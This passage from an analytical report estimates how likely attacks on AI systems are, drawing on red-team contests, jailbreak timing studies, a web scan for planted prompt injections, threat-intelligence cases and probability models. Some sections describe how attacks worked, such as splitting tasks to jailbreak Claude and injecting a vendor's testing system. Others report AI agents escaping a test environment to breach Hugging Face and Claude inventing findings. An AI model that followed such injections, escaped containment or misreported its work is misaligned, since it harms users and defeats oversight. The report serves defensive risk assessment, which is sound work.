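Part of the difference comes from the definition of success. In the IPI Arena one harmful action was enough, but a team in the February challenge had to pass eight levels. Counting each level passed by the four winning teams as a success would give one success in about 9,400 chats, and including the levels that other participants passed would raise that rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a success rate of 4.4%, or about one in 23, in a separate test of the classifiers that counted each jailbreak on its own. Without the classifiers, the rate was 86%.

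How many days an attack takes depends heavily on how many people attempt it. If each of the 300,000 chats took one minute, the participants spent about 5,000 hours in total, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. A lone criminal should therefore not expect to succeed within eight days, although a gang of hundreds might.

Prize money per success depends on the sponsor's budget as well as the defence. If Gray Swan had doubled its prizes and received the same attacks, Opus would have appeared twice as strong. The measure also fails when nobody succeeds. Anthropic paid no rewards for a universal jailbreak of its prototype in two months, but it would also have paid none if nobody had wanted to attack it.

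### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

Timing skilled people individually gives a better estimate of effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak that got the first system to answer requests for help with biological misuse. They took more than 7 hours to find one for the second, about 40 times as long.

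At an assumed wage of $200 an hour, the labour cost rose from about $33 to $1,400. That is a real improvement, but the criminal and the state group could afford either sum. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the second one.

The 10 minutes and the 7 hours also measure different kinds of work. For the first system, the expert found and applied an already public vulnerability, whereas the second required a new jailbreak. If someone published the new jailbreak, the next attacker might also need only minutes, until the developer blocked it. Time to jailbreak can therefore fall without any change to the model, so a developer has to measure it again whenever a new attack becomes public.

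Two systems are not enough to establish a trend, and AISI chose one of the categories that developers defend most heavily. In its latest tests for that report, basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some systems. AISI usually found models much easier to jailbreak for requests outside biological misuse. It also jailbroke open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, very quickly, because an attacker can switch off their additional safeguards and cheaply remove their trained refusals.

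More capable models did not reliably take longer to break. In data from the 2025 contest, general capability explained less than a tenth of the variation in resistance between models. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort developers put into their safeguards. The seven hours are therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to break an email assistant, even one built on the same model, because its developer may have put little effort into defending against injections.

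### How results depend on who attacks, and for how long

More recent tests show how much expert guidance changes the result. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes tests in which FAR.AI, a research non-profit, combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques. It tested each of four models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area.

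The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5, and the expert-guided search found 385. If each came from a separate attack, the success rate rose from 6.3% to 77%. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from 1.8% to 46%. A developer that ran only the random search would have seriously underestimated what a knowledgeable attacker could do with public techniques. Neither search found a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so expertise in combining known techniques was not enough against those two models.

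A large crowd may contain very few such experts. Gray Swan's community had grown to about 15,000 people, but only 464 took part in the first IPI Arena, and Dziemian and colleagues say that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. They found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. Four of these groups came from one person each. The largest group used a story about a simulated world with its own control panel and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If its inventor had not taken part, the contest might have made several models look safer.

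The length of a test also affects what it finds. In the IPI Arena, successes against several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, began to accumulate faster somewhere between the 4,000th and the 9,000th attempt, possibly because contestants had discovered a reusable strategy. A test of 3,000 attempts would have missed this increase. Over the whole contest, successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, so there was no sign that contestants were running out of attacks.

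Attackers also improve over repeated rounds. Gray Swan added OpenAI's o3 late in the 2025 contest, after contestants had spent weeks practising on other models. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3. Similarly, a developer's new model may do worse than last year's simply because the testers have improved. To separate changes in the model from changes in the testers' skill, the developer could have the same people attack both versions in a random order during the same week, without telling them which is which.

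### From prize money to a criminal's cost

Prize money in these contests is an unreliable estimate of what an attack would cost a criminal. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out how the $171,800 for the 2025 contest was to be divided, including $10,000 for finding harmless requests that models wrongly refused. The remaining $161,800 comes to about $2.60 for each of the 62,000 successful attacks, a rate at which few people could make a living.

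Contestants evidently compete for other reasons too. The ten people with the most successes in 2025 could get fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and AISI. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) quotes a prizewinner who valued learning things he could use in his work training language models. In Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a security engineer says he began attacking models for fun. He earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year, or less than $10 per challenge.

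A contestant has a financial reason to take part if

$$pW + B > ch,$$

where *p* is the chance of winning, *W* the prize, *B* the value of everything else the contestant gets out of it, *h* the hours of work and *c* what an hour of their time is worth. For a criminal, the condition is

$$qG - R > kt + m,$$

where *q* is the chance that the attack pays off, *G* the gain, *R* the expected loss from being caught, *t* the hours, *k* the value of an hour and *m* the money spent on accounts and computing. The contest reveals *W*, which does not appear in the second condition at all.

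The prize can be far below the cost of the work. In Anthropic's first bounty, even if one participant had won the $15,000, it would have come to only $5 for each of the 3,000 hours, which would have cost $150,000 at $50 an hour. A sponsor pays only the winners, but a criminal organisation that employs its attackers also has to pay for failed attempts.

The reward can also be far above the cost of finding a jailbreak. FAR.AI's search found a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Grok's developer had offered Anthropic's later maximum of $25,000 for one, the reward would have been over 400 times the cost of the search. On Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the search cost more than $14,200 without finding any. That figure is the cost of failing with known techniques, and someone with a new idea might succeed for less.

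Contestants worked under conditions that were easier than a criminal's in some ways and harder in others. They had legal permission, and they learned immediately from Gray Swan's AI judges whether an attack had counted. A criminal who emails a stranger's AI assistant may never learn why nothing happened. But the 2025 rules banned automated tools and prohibited contestants from sharing successful attacks until 30 days after the event. Criminals can ignore both rules and spend months on a target that is valuable enough. Gray Swan's site rules also exclude people in Russia, North Korea and three other countries, so its contests could not measure the skills of attackers there.

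Sponsors could make their contests more informative by paying a sample of participants by the hour, whether or not they succeed, and publishing their hours, queries and experience. They could also start with a low reward and raise it each week until someone delivers a working attack. The final reward would still reflect the contestants' legal safety and the pleasure some take in winning, but the attackers would have helped to set it.

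## Observations of real attackers

Unlike contest participants, criminals and state groups don't report the hours they spend on attacks, so developers have to infer who they are from the traces they leave. Developers see only the traces left in places that someone happened to be monitoring.

### Accounts, incidents and shared leads

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. Automated safeguards had flagged some of the accounts, and staff investigations had found others. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the most common use of AI was to write attack tools such as malware, which 67.3% of the accounts (about 560) had done. That percentage covers only people who used Claude and were caught. An attacker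 who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no log with any developer, and one who hides their purpose well is less likely to be caught.

Even a complete log covers only one company's part of an operation, and attackers may use different models at different points in their work, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts behind a propaganda campaign in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and OpenAI mostly did not see them creating campaign material. Such reports are also a poor measure of success. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* mentions internal reports that appeared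 to exaggerate the campaigns' effect.

Investigators who count attackers by the accounts in a log can also mistake victims for attackers when the attacker uses stolen API keys. An API key is a code that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The hacker's software switched between keys so that its traffic blended in with the owners' traffic.

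Incident reports describe attacks from the victim's side. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) covers a case that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated in the second quarter of 2026. The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used AI agents to steal thousands of other parties' login credentials in less than six hours. A report like this shows that an attack reached its target and did harm, which an account log often cannot. But incident reports leave out intrusions that nobody noticed and those for which the victim never sought help.

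Investigators' findings also depend on how careless attackers are. The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks attackers for Google. It discovered more than 23,800 stolen secrets because the group holding them had left the server open to the internet, so a more careful group would not have appeared in that report.

Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing leads. Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026) describes how a tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to a scam network in Cambodia. OpenAI could read the scammers' claims about hundreds of targets, but it could not verify what the victims had lost. Sharing also creates a risk of double counting. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on a method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi, which it called CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic's September report describes the same method under GTG-20006,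 its name for the group behind it. A reader who added up the two companies' cases would count the same campaign twice.

### Google's scan of public web pages

Prompt injections on public web pages are easier to observe, because anyone can search for them. In 2026, Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that stores 2 to 3 billion pages from the English-speaking web each month. A simple search for suspicious phrases mostly returned research papers and articles that quote prompt injections to explain them. Google therefore first selected pages with well-known phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. It then used Gemini to assess what the text was for and whether it looked out of place on the page, and people checked what remained.

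| Category | What the planted text tries to do |
|---|---|
| Harmless prank | Change the tone in which an assistant talks |
| Helpful guidance | Add useful context to an AI summary of the page |
| Search promotion | Get assistants to recommend one business over others |
| Deterrence | Keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading |
| Data theft | Send private information to the attacker |
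| Destruction | Delete the files on the user's computer |

Google counts the last two categories as malicious. It found only a small number of attempts at data theft, and the example it shows is a website author's experiment. It did not see significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. The destructive instructions were crude, and Google thought they were unlikely to work.

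The search method may partly explain this low sophistication. It looks for familiar phrases, so it is less likely to find original attacks, and Google acknowledges that it may have missed uncommon wording. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. The scan therefore provides no direct evidence about injections sent by email, which are the kind that threaten the email assistant.

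Google found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It does not give the number of pages or state whether the figure allows for changes in the size of the archive, which alone could produce a rise of that size. Google takes the increase as a sign of growing interest in such attacks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several websites. This suggests that some people use shared tools, which gives Google's interpretation some support. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

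A count of planted instructions is not a count of victims. The expected number of victims is

$$V = \sum_{j} n_j\, f_j\, h_j,$$

where $n_j$ is the number of times AI agents read page *j*, $f_j$ is the share of those readings in which the agent follows the instruction, and $h_j$ is the share of those cases in which harm results. A thousand pages that no agent ever opens produce no victims. A single page that agents open 50,000 times produces 100 if one reading in 500 ends in harm. An instruction to delete files is also harmless to a chatbot that can only write summaries. Google's scan estimates how many terms the sum has, but none of the three factors. Developers could estimate them from their own assistants' logs, which can show what an agent read and what it did next.

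Criminals have also used prompt injection for profit against a different target, in attacks that a web scan would not have found. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking group, GTG-50020, that planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system. The system disclosed the credentials it held, including API keys for several companies' models. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days using similar techniques.

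### Goals, skill and resources

Most of the cases in the threat reports involve people misusing a model as a tool against someone else, so they are more useful to the model's developer than to the maker of an email assistant. The table describes six of these cases. Anthropic, which gives each group a GTG ("Generative Threat Group") number, reported the first five, and the last is the network OpenAI found in Cambodia.

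| Attacker | Goal | Skill | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Government mail and drone technology, mainly from Ukraine and Europe | Builds its own malware; AI agents rewrite it when security software detects it | Compromised suppliers of hotel Wi-Fi, disposable servers |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage | Information from governments and companies; unknown flaws in security products | Produced working exploits, though two members were undergraduates | AI agents that search for flaws around the clock |
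| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Data to sell or hold to ransom | Mixed; one exposed the address of his own server | Ten rented cloud servers, AI keys stolen from victims |
| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking criminals | Ransom, AI keys and a pre-release Claude model | Found one attack that worked and repeated it | Stolen keys, a free attack program |
| GTG-50029, French-speaking political hacker | Data on European parties and media | Exploited an undocumented WordPress flaw with Claude's help | One person, stolen keys |
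| Cambodian scam network | Money from individuals | Persuasion rather than hacking | Many staff, some possibly held against their will |

The attackers' goals are close to those in the earlier threat model, but their skill and resources now match those goals less closely. Anthropic says that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. In its study of the 832 accounts, it concluded that the most dangerous users differ from the rest in how they coordinate AI agents, rather than in technical skill.

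Anthropic chose the September cases because they were notable, and it says they are not typical. The cases show that one person with stolen keys can run a campaign against several organisations, but they don't show how many people do. Anthropic's estimates of how much AI helped are also judgements, because nobody has observed the same hacker attempting the same campaign without Claude.

Stolen access can make attacks cheaper. In September 2026, GTIG described the price of premium models and computing power as one of the main barriers for attackers. Two months later, Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reported on thefts in which attackers ran up more than $100,000 of a victim's AI charges in one day. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*, a German report on the same findings, gives underground prices of $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. At those prices,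 an attack search with 5,000 queries of 2,000 tokens each would cost between $1 and $250. A developer who estimates attack cost from official prices will therefore overstate it for a criminal who buys stolen access. The buyer also gets some protection from detection, because the provider's log shows the key owner's name.

In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that the group had seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, which it had not yet seen in September. The system, exploit_agent, compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update repaired, writes an attack on that flaw and launches it. GTIG found it on another server that its owner had left exposed, so the first such system may have appeared before November.

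Most attackers GTIG observed still relied on weaknesses that defenders already knew about. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers now exploit these weaknesses much faster and on a much larger scale. GTIG also found that the new tools sacrifice stealth for speed, which makes them easier to catch. Many published exploits do not work, including hundreds that appeared online after the official October 2026 patches for two flaws in the programming language PHP. Each one took defenders time to check, but counting them as attacks would badly overstate the danger.

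### The GTG-1002 espionage case

The case that drew the most attention to autonomous attacks came a year earlier. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic detected an operation in mid-September 2025 by a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The operators jailbroke Claude across a whole campaign, rather than in a single conversation, by presenting the work as legitimate security testing and dividing it into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

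MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026* summarises Anthropic's figures for one campaign, in which a group tried to break into about 30 organisations around the world and succeeded in a few cases. AI agents carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign. People stepped in at four to six decision points in each attempt, which makes 120 to 180 decisions for 30 targets. Even at an hour each, one person could have made them all in about a month. This excludes the work of building the attack system, which the group had to do once.

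The 80% to 90% figure is a weak measure of autonomy because it depends on how one divides a campaign into steps. Choosing the target and deciding whether to use a stolen password may be a small part of the work, yet the rest depends on them. The model also did not necessarily succeed at the steps it carried out. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

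Outsiders have had little opportunity to check Anthropic's observations. The training company AI CERTs mentions researchers who urge caution because independent validation is limited. The doubt is most serious for the attribution to China, since Anthropic held the account records and other companies did not. Anthropic's September 2026 report is worded more carefully, referring to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign" without naming a country in that passage, though this may only be a difference in drafting. But if sophistication no longer identifies an attacker, the technical quality of the 2025 operation is weaker evidence of a state's involvement than it seemed at the time.

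The attacker's identity affects the threat model. A state group might repeat the attempt for years against the same 30 organisations, while criminals would probably move on to easier targets. The method matters whoever used it. Anthropic says it has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, and that free programs reproduce much of it. GTIG discovered exploit_agent from different evidence, which makes extensive automation more plausible but doesn't confirm the details of the 2025 case.

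### When the attackers are AI agents

Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* describes a July 2026 attack with no human attacker. Experimental agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and used exposed credentials and software flaws to get into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The agents fit none of the columns in the earlier table. Unlike a criminal, they gave up no wages by attacking and could not go to prison, and OpenAI paid for their computing power. Raising the cost of an attack, the aim that Microsoft's red team adopted from conventional cybersecurity, may do little to discourage an attacker that does not bear the cost. Technical limits on what the agents can reach, or stopping the test, would still work.

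The breach also happened during development. In the usual life cycle, the model is the target at that stage, and outside attackers matter most after release. A developer would have to include its own agents in the testing environment's threat model as attackers with insider access. Testing one agent at a time could also miss attacks that require several agents to cooperate.

One incident is not enough to estimate how often this happens, but it may still prove expensive for OpenAI. California's attorney general sued the company over the incident in November 2026, alleging inadequate safeguards and misleading statements about safety. OpenAI rejects the allegations and says it has investigated the incident, strengthened its security and published technical and independent reports.

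### Emulating likely adversaries

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of conventional cyber red teaming. Conventional teams already have methods for emulating realistic adversaries and formal rules on what they may do during an exercise. AI specialists would add what those teams lack, such as knowledge of how models fail and of flaws that software updates cannot remove. The proposal would answer Feffer and colleagues' complaint that nobody could tell whom a developer's red team represented.

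European banks already test themselves in this way. Under TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018, a threat intelligence provider studies which groups are likely to attack a particular bank, what they want and how they usually work, and uses this to write attack scenarios. A red team then carries out the scenarios against the bank's live systems. Only a small control group inside the bank knows about the exercise, so the defenders respond as they would to a real intrusion, which lets the exercise measure detection too. Afterwards, the red team and the defenders review the exercise together. EU law now requires certain financial firms to undergo a threat-led test at least every three years.

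The maker of the email assistant could build its scenarios from the cases above. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for secrets that developers had left in the code. A red team emulating him would start by searching the company's own mobile app for the key that the assistant uses, and might never write a prompt injection. A second scenario could follow GTG-50020 and plant instructions in material that the developer's testing system reads. A third could follow the suspected North Korean attackers in GTIG's November report, who altered the settings file of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so that starting the program downloaded malware. Training the model against injections would not have stopped that attack, because it bypassed the model.

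These scenarios would also produce better data on attack cost than a search for any attack that works. The red team would have the attacker's budget and tools, and the defenders would record when they noticed the attack. If the red team finds the key in the mobile app in ten minutes, the developer knows to fix that first.

The banking model needs some changes before it suits AI products. Three years between exercises is far too long when the evidence on autonomous attacks can change in two months. An exercise on live mailboxes would expose customers' private messages, so the team would need to use invented accounts inside the real product. Banks have decades of evidence about who robs them, but there is so little evidence on prompt injections against email assistants that an intelligence provider would have to guess at much of the scenario.

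### Why worst-case tests are still needed

A serious weakness of emulation is that observed attackers lag behind possible ones. The data-theft prompts that researchers published in 2025 were still not widely used on the public web by February 2026. The GTG-1002 operating model spread from one group's campaign to every class of attacker in Anthropic's investigations in about ten months. A red team that emulated only attackers on record in November 2025 would have treated it as a method for well-funded states, but by the following September a developer would have needed to defend against a lone hacker using it.

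Developers also have to make some decisions, such as which permissions to give an email assistant, long before the relevant attackers appear. The adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues are a better guide to these decisions than any threat report. If a determined attacker can nearly always get the model to follow a malicious instruction, the assistant should not send mail without confirmation, even if no criminal has yet tried to exploit it.

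Worst-case tests are much less useful for deciding what to repair first. When almost every defence fails, the results do not show which one criminals will exploit first, and a developer could spend months on an attack that nobody attempts while an exposed key remains in the mobile app. Threat intelligence is better for setting priorities, as long as the developer remembers which attackers it tends to miss.

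The two kinds of test are more useful together if the red team records what each worst-case attack required, such as a stolen key, a particular program or a week of an expert's time. When a threat report shows that criminals have acquired the same thing, the developer can look up which attacks they can now carry out and take those old results more seriously. Estimating how often criminals will attempt these attacks still requires a model.

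## Models that turn test results into attack likelihood

To turn a red team's success rate into an attack likelihood, a developer also has to estimate how often attackers try and how often their attacks reach the model. The three numbers are easy to combine, but good values for them are hard to find. Researchers have proposed estimating the missing values using measurements of attackers' time, expert opinion, and forecasts based on failed attacks.

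### From attempts to a yearly probability

Suppose that outsiders send λ malicious emails a year to users of the email assistant. A share *r* of them reaches the model, and a share *q* of those succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks per year is then λ*rq*. If the attempts are independent, the number of successes roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare events that happen separately. The chance of at least one success is

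$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda r q}.$$

The values below are assumptions for illustration and do not describe any real product.

| Input | Assumed value | Where a better value could come from |
|---|---|---|
| λ, attempts per year | 2,000 | Threat intelligence and the developer's abuse reports |
| *r*, chance of reaching the model | 0.01 | Tests of the whole product, including its mail filters |
| *q*, chance of success once there | 0.05 | Adaptive red teaming |

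With these values, the developer should expect one successful attack a year on average. The chance of at least one is 63% over a year and 8% over a single month, so a likelihood is hard to interpret without the period it covers.

When attacks are common, the expected number of successes is more useful than the probability of at least one. If λ rises to 20,000, the expected number is ten and the probability is above 99.99%. Doubling λ to 40,000 would double the expected number but hardly change the probability.

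Independence is a strong assumption, because real attackers send the same text to many people. Suppose all 2,000 emails carry one text, which works on every assistant it reaches in 5% of years and never works in the others. The expected number of successes is still one a year, but the chance of any success falls to about 5%, and a year when the text works has about 20 victims at once. A developer planning its incident response would want to know whether successes are likely to be independent or to occur together.

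λ and *q* can also rise together when someone publishes a cheap attack. If both become five times as large, the expected number of successes rises from 1 to 25, but a developer who updates only *q* would expect 5.

### What repeated attempts add

An attacker may try the same target more than once. If each try has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 tries succeeds is

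$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

But a 2% success rate can also mean that 2% of assistants always follow the injected instruction and the other 98% never do. In that case, attacking each assistant 50 times succeeds against no more of them than attacking each one once. A test that attacks each assistant once gives the same result in both situations, so the red team has to attack the same assistants repeatedly to find out which situation applies.

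*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests on AgentDojo with an agent running on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers tried to make the agent carry out five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with a single try to 80% with 25 tries at each attack.

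If every try had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 tries would have succeeded in practically every case. Yet 20% of cases resisted all 25, which suggests that some cases were much harder than others and that the attacker's luck explains only part of the result. A case that resists 25 tries could still have a success rate of up to 11% per try, by the earlier calculation for runs without a success.

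A developer who uses such results has to decide what counts as an attempt. If an attacker can send 25 emails to each user, the developer can treat the series as one attempt with a success rate of 80%. Multiplying 25 emails by a success rate of 57% per email would give about 14 successes per user, which counts the same victim many times. Each extra email also gives the user another chance to notice something odd, a risk that CAISI's tests did not include.

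The five tasks also differed widely in success rate and harm, which the average does not show. Attacks that made the agent download and run a malicious program often succeeded, and they could open the user's computer to many further attacks. Stealing large amounts of data worked less often but would do far more harm than sending a stray email. A developer needs a separate likelihood for each goal, because an attacker who wants a ransom gains nothing from making the agent send harmless emails, however often that works.

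### What a clean test leaves possible

Suppose a red team runs 300 independent attacks and every one fails. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. If the developer puts 0.01 into the yearly formula in place of 0.05, the upper limit on the chance of at least one successful attack within a year is 18%. To lower that limit to 1% with the same λ and *r*, the red team would need about 6,000 attacks without a success.

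This limit applies only to attackers who draw their attacks from the same pool as the testers. If a pool holds 10,000 wordings and ten of them always work, a random wording succeeds once in a thousand times, so the testers' limit of 1% is correct for random wordings. Their 300 random draws will miss all ten about 74% of the time. But an attacker who keeps revising the text until it works, and then sends only that version, has a success rate of 100%.

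CAISI measured how much such adaptation can change *q*. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against the new version of Claude. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. If one attack a year reaches the model on average, the yearly chance of a successful attack is 10% at the 11% success rate and 56% at the 81% rate. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and workplace chat settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the product.

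### When an attack pays for itself

The yearly formula takes the number of attempts as given, but a criminal will probably stop trying if the attack loses money. Let *F* be the fixed cost of developing an attack, *N* the number of targets and *c* the cost of sending it to each one. The criminal spends *F* + *Nc* and can expect *Nrq* victims. The attack breaks even if each victim is worth

$$V^* = \frac{F + Nc}{Nrq}.$$

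Suppose *F* is $10, in line with the cost of under $10 in the Gemini study, and there are 10,000 targets, each email costs $0.001 and *r* = 0.01. The first row of the table uses a success rate of 50%. The other rows use 5%, and each changes at most one other assumption.

| Situation | Expected victims | Break-even value per victim |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.5 | 50 | $0.40 |
| *q* = 0.05 | 5 | $4 |
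| *q* = 0.05, and a better filter cuts *r* to 0.001 | 0.5 | $40 |
| *q* = 0.05, and development costs $1,000 | 5 | $202 |
| *q* = 0.05, and the developer blocks the text after 100 targets | 0.05 | $202 |

Cutting the success rate from 50% to 5% is a large improvement for users, since it prevents nine out of ten attacks that would have succeeded. But if a stolen password is worth $50 and the break-even value is $4, the criminal still makes a good profit and has no financial reason to stop, so a developer who hopes to deter this criminal has to do more than lower *q*.

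Blocking the text after 100 targets raises the break-even value as much as a hundredfold increase in development cost, because both raise the fixed cost per target, *F/N*, from 0.1 to 10 cents. Quick detection may be much easier for a developer to achieve than a hundredfold increase in development cost, which the best model defences in the earlier experiments did not come close to. Quick detection also reduces the number of victims, while a higher development cost does so only if it deters the criminal.

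The formula leaves out the risk of arrest, which would raise the break-even value, and the chance to reuse an attack on another product, which would lower it. It is also of little use for the state group from the earlier threat model, because a state can easily afford the sums involved. With one target, *q* = 0.05 and the same *r*, the group's break-even value would be about $20,000, or $400 if research on the official raised *r* to 0.5.

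### Forecasting from attacks that failed

A failed attack still contains information about *q*. The same text, sent a thousand times, might work three times, because a model's answers vary. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this share the text's elicitation probability. They use it to forecast how a model will respond to far more attacks than a developer can test. If an attacker sends *n* different texts once each, and text *i* has elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance that at least one works is

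$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Much of this risk often comes from a few unusually effective texts, which a small test set will probably not include. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how effective the best text in a larger set will be. Let $p_{(n)}$ be the elicitation probability that only one text in *n* exceeds. They found that it roughly follows

$$-\ln p_{(n)} \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where the constants *C* and *k* come from a line fitted to the ten most effective texts in the test set.

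An invented example with two points instead of ten shows the calculation. Suppose the best of 100 texts works once in 10,000 tries, and the best of 1,000 texts works once in 1,000 tries. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Each further tenfold increase in the number of texts should reduce it by another quarter, to 5.2 for 10,000 texts and 3.9 for 100,000. The corresponding success rates are about 0.6% and 2%. The developer should therefore expect the best of 100,000 texts to work about once in 50 tries, even though no text seen so far has worked more than once in 1,000.

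To check their method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with results from larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the versions of those models before safety training.

When the method used 900 requests to forecast how effective the most effective of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all combinations of sizes, the share was 72%. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution of scores. But the first method's average error was still a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

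Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one fixed sentence, which is quick to calculate but a poor stand-in for a useful answer. In a smaller test, the team sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The forecasts in this test were right 75% of the time about whether the most effective request would work in more than half of tries.

The method can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues used it to forecast whether a cheap or an expensive model would find the more effective attack for the same money. They were right 63% of the time, not much better than the 54% they would have got by always guessing the more common answer. When the two models' best attacks differed in effectiveness by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

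The forecasts estimate only what happens once an attack reaches the model, so a developer still needs λ and *r* from elsewhere. In the email example, a tenfold error in *q* would change the yearly probability from 63% to either 10% or almost 100%.

The more serious limitation is that the simulated attackers never learned from their failures. All the requests for a given substance came from the same prompt, and Jones and colleagues assumed that future requests would resemble those in the test. CAISI's rise from 11% to 81% came from people who changed their approach for one model, and extrapolating from the old attacks would not have predicted it. The method is better suited to estimating what happens when many people send ordinary attacks. There, it has an advantage over counting successes because it can indicate a risk before any attack has succeeded.

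### From hours of evasion to yearly risk

Some attackers need hundreds of answers from a model over several months, so the time they lose to its safeguards matters more to them than whether a single request succeeds. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses that lost time to estimate a yearly risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one is for a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices who have less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm.

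Experts estimate the number of attempts per year *a*, the damage per success *D*, and how long attackers are willing to keep going. They also estimate the chance *p*(*t*) that an attempt succeeds after *t* days. If *f*(*t*) is the distribution of the time that attackers invest, the yearly risk is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

The red team measures how much the safeguards slow an attacker down. Suppose that an attacker with an unprotected model makes *Q* requests a day, and that getting *m* requests past the safeguards takes *E*(*m*) extra days. Then

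$$p_{\text{protected}}\!\left(\frac{m}{Q} + E(m)\right) = p_{\text{unprotected}}\!\left(\frac{m}{Q}\right).$$

The attacker makes the same progress as before, only later, and some attackers will have given up by then.

For example, suppose a novice makes five requests per day of work and the safeguards add 0.3 days to each. Work that takes 40 days on the unprotected model then takes 100. Suppose also that the chance of success on the unprotected model is 3% after 16 days, 10% after 40 and 20% after 100. Of ten attempts a year, eight last 40 days and two last 100.

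Without safeguards, the expected number of successes is 8 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.20 = 1.2 a year. With safeguards, a 40-day attempt gets only as far as a 16-day attempt does without them, and the expected number falls to 8 × 0.03 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.44. If 0.2 attempts a year would succeed without any AI model, the model adds 1.0 successes a year without safeguards and 0.24 with them. Clymer and colleagues call this added risk the uplift.

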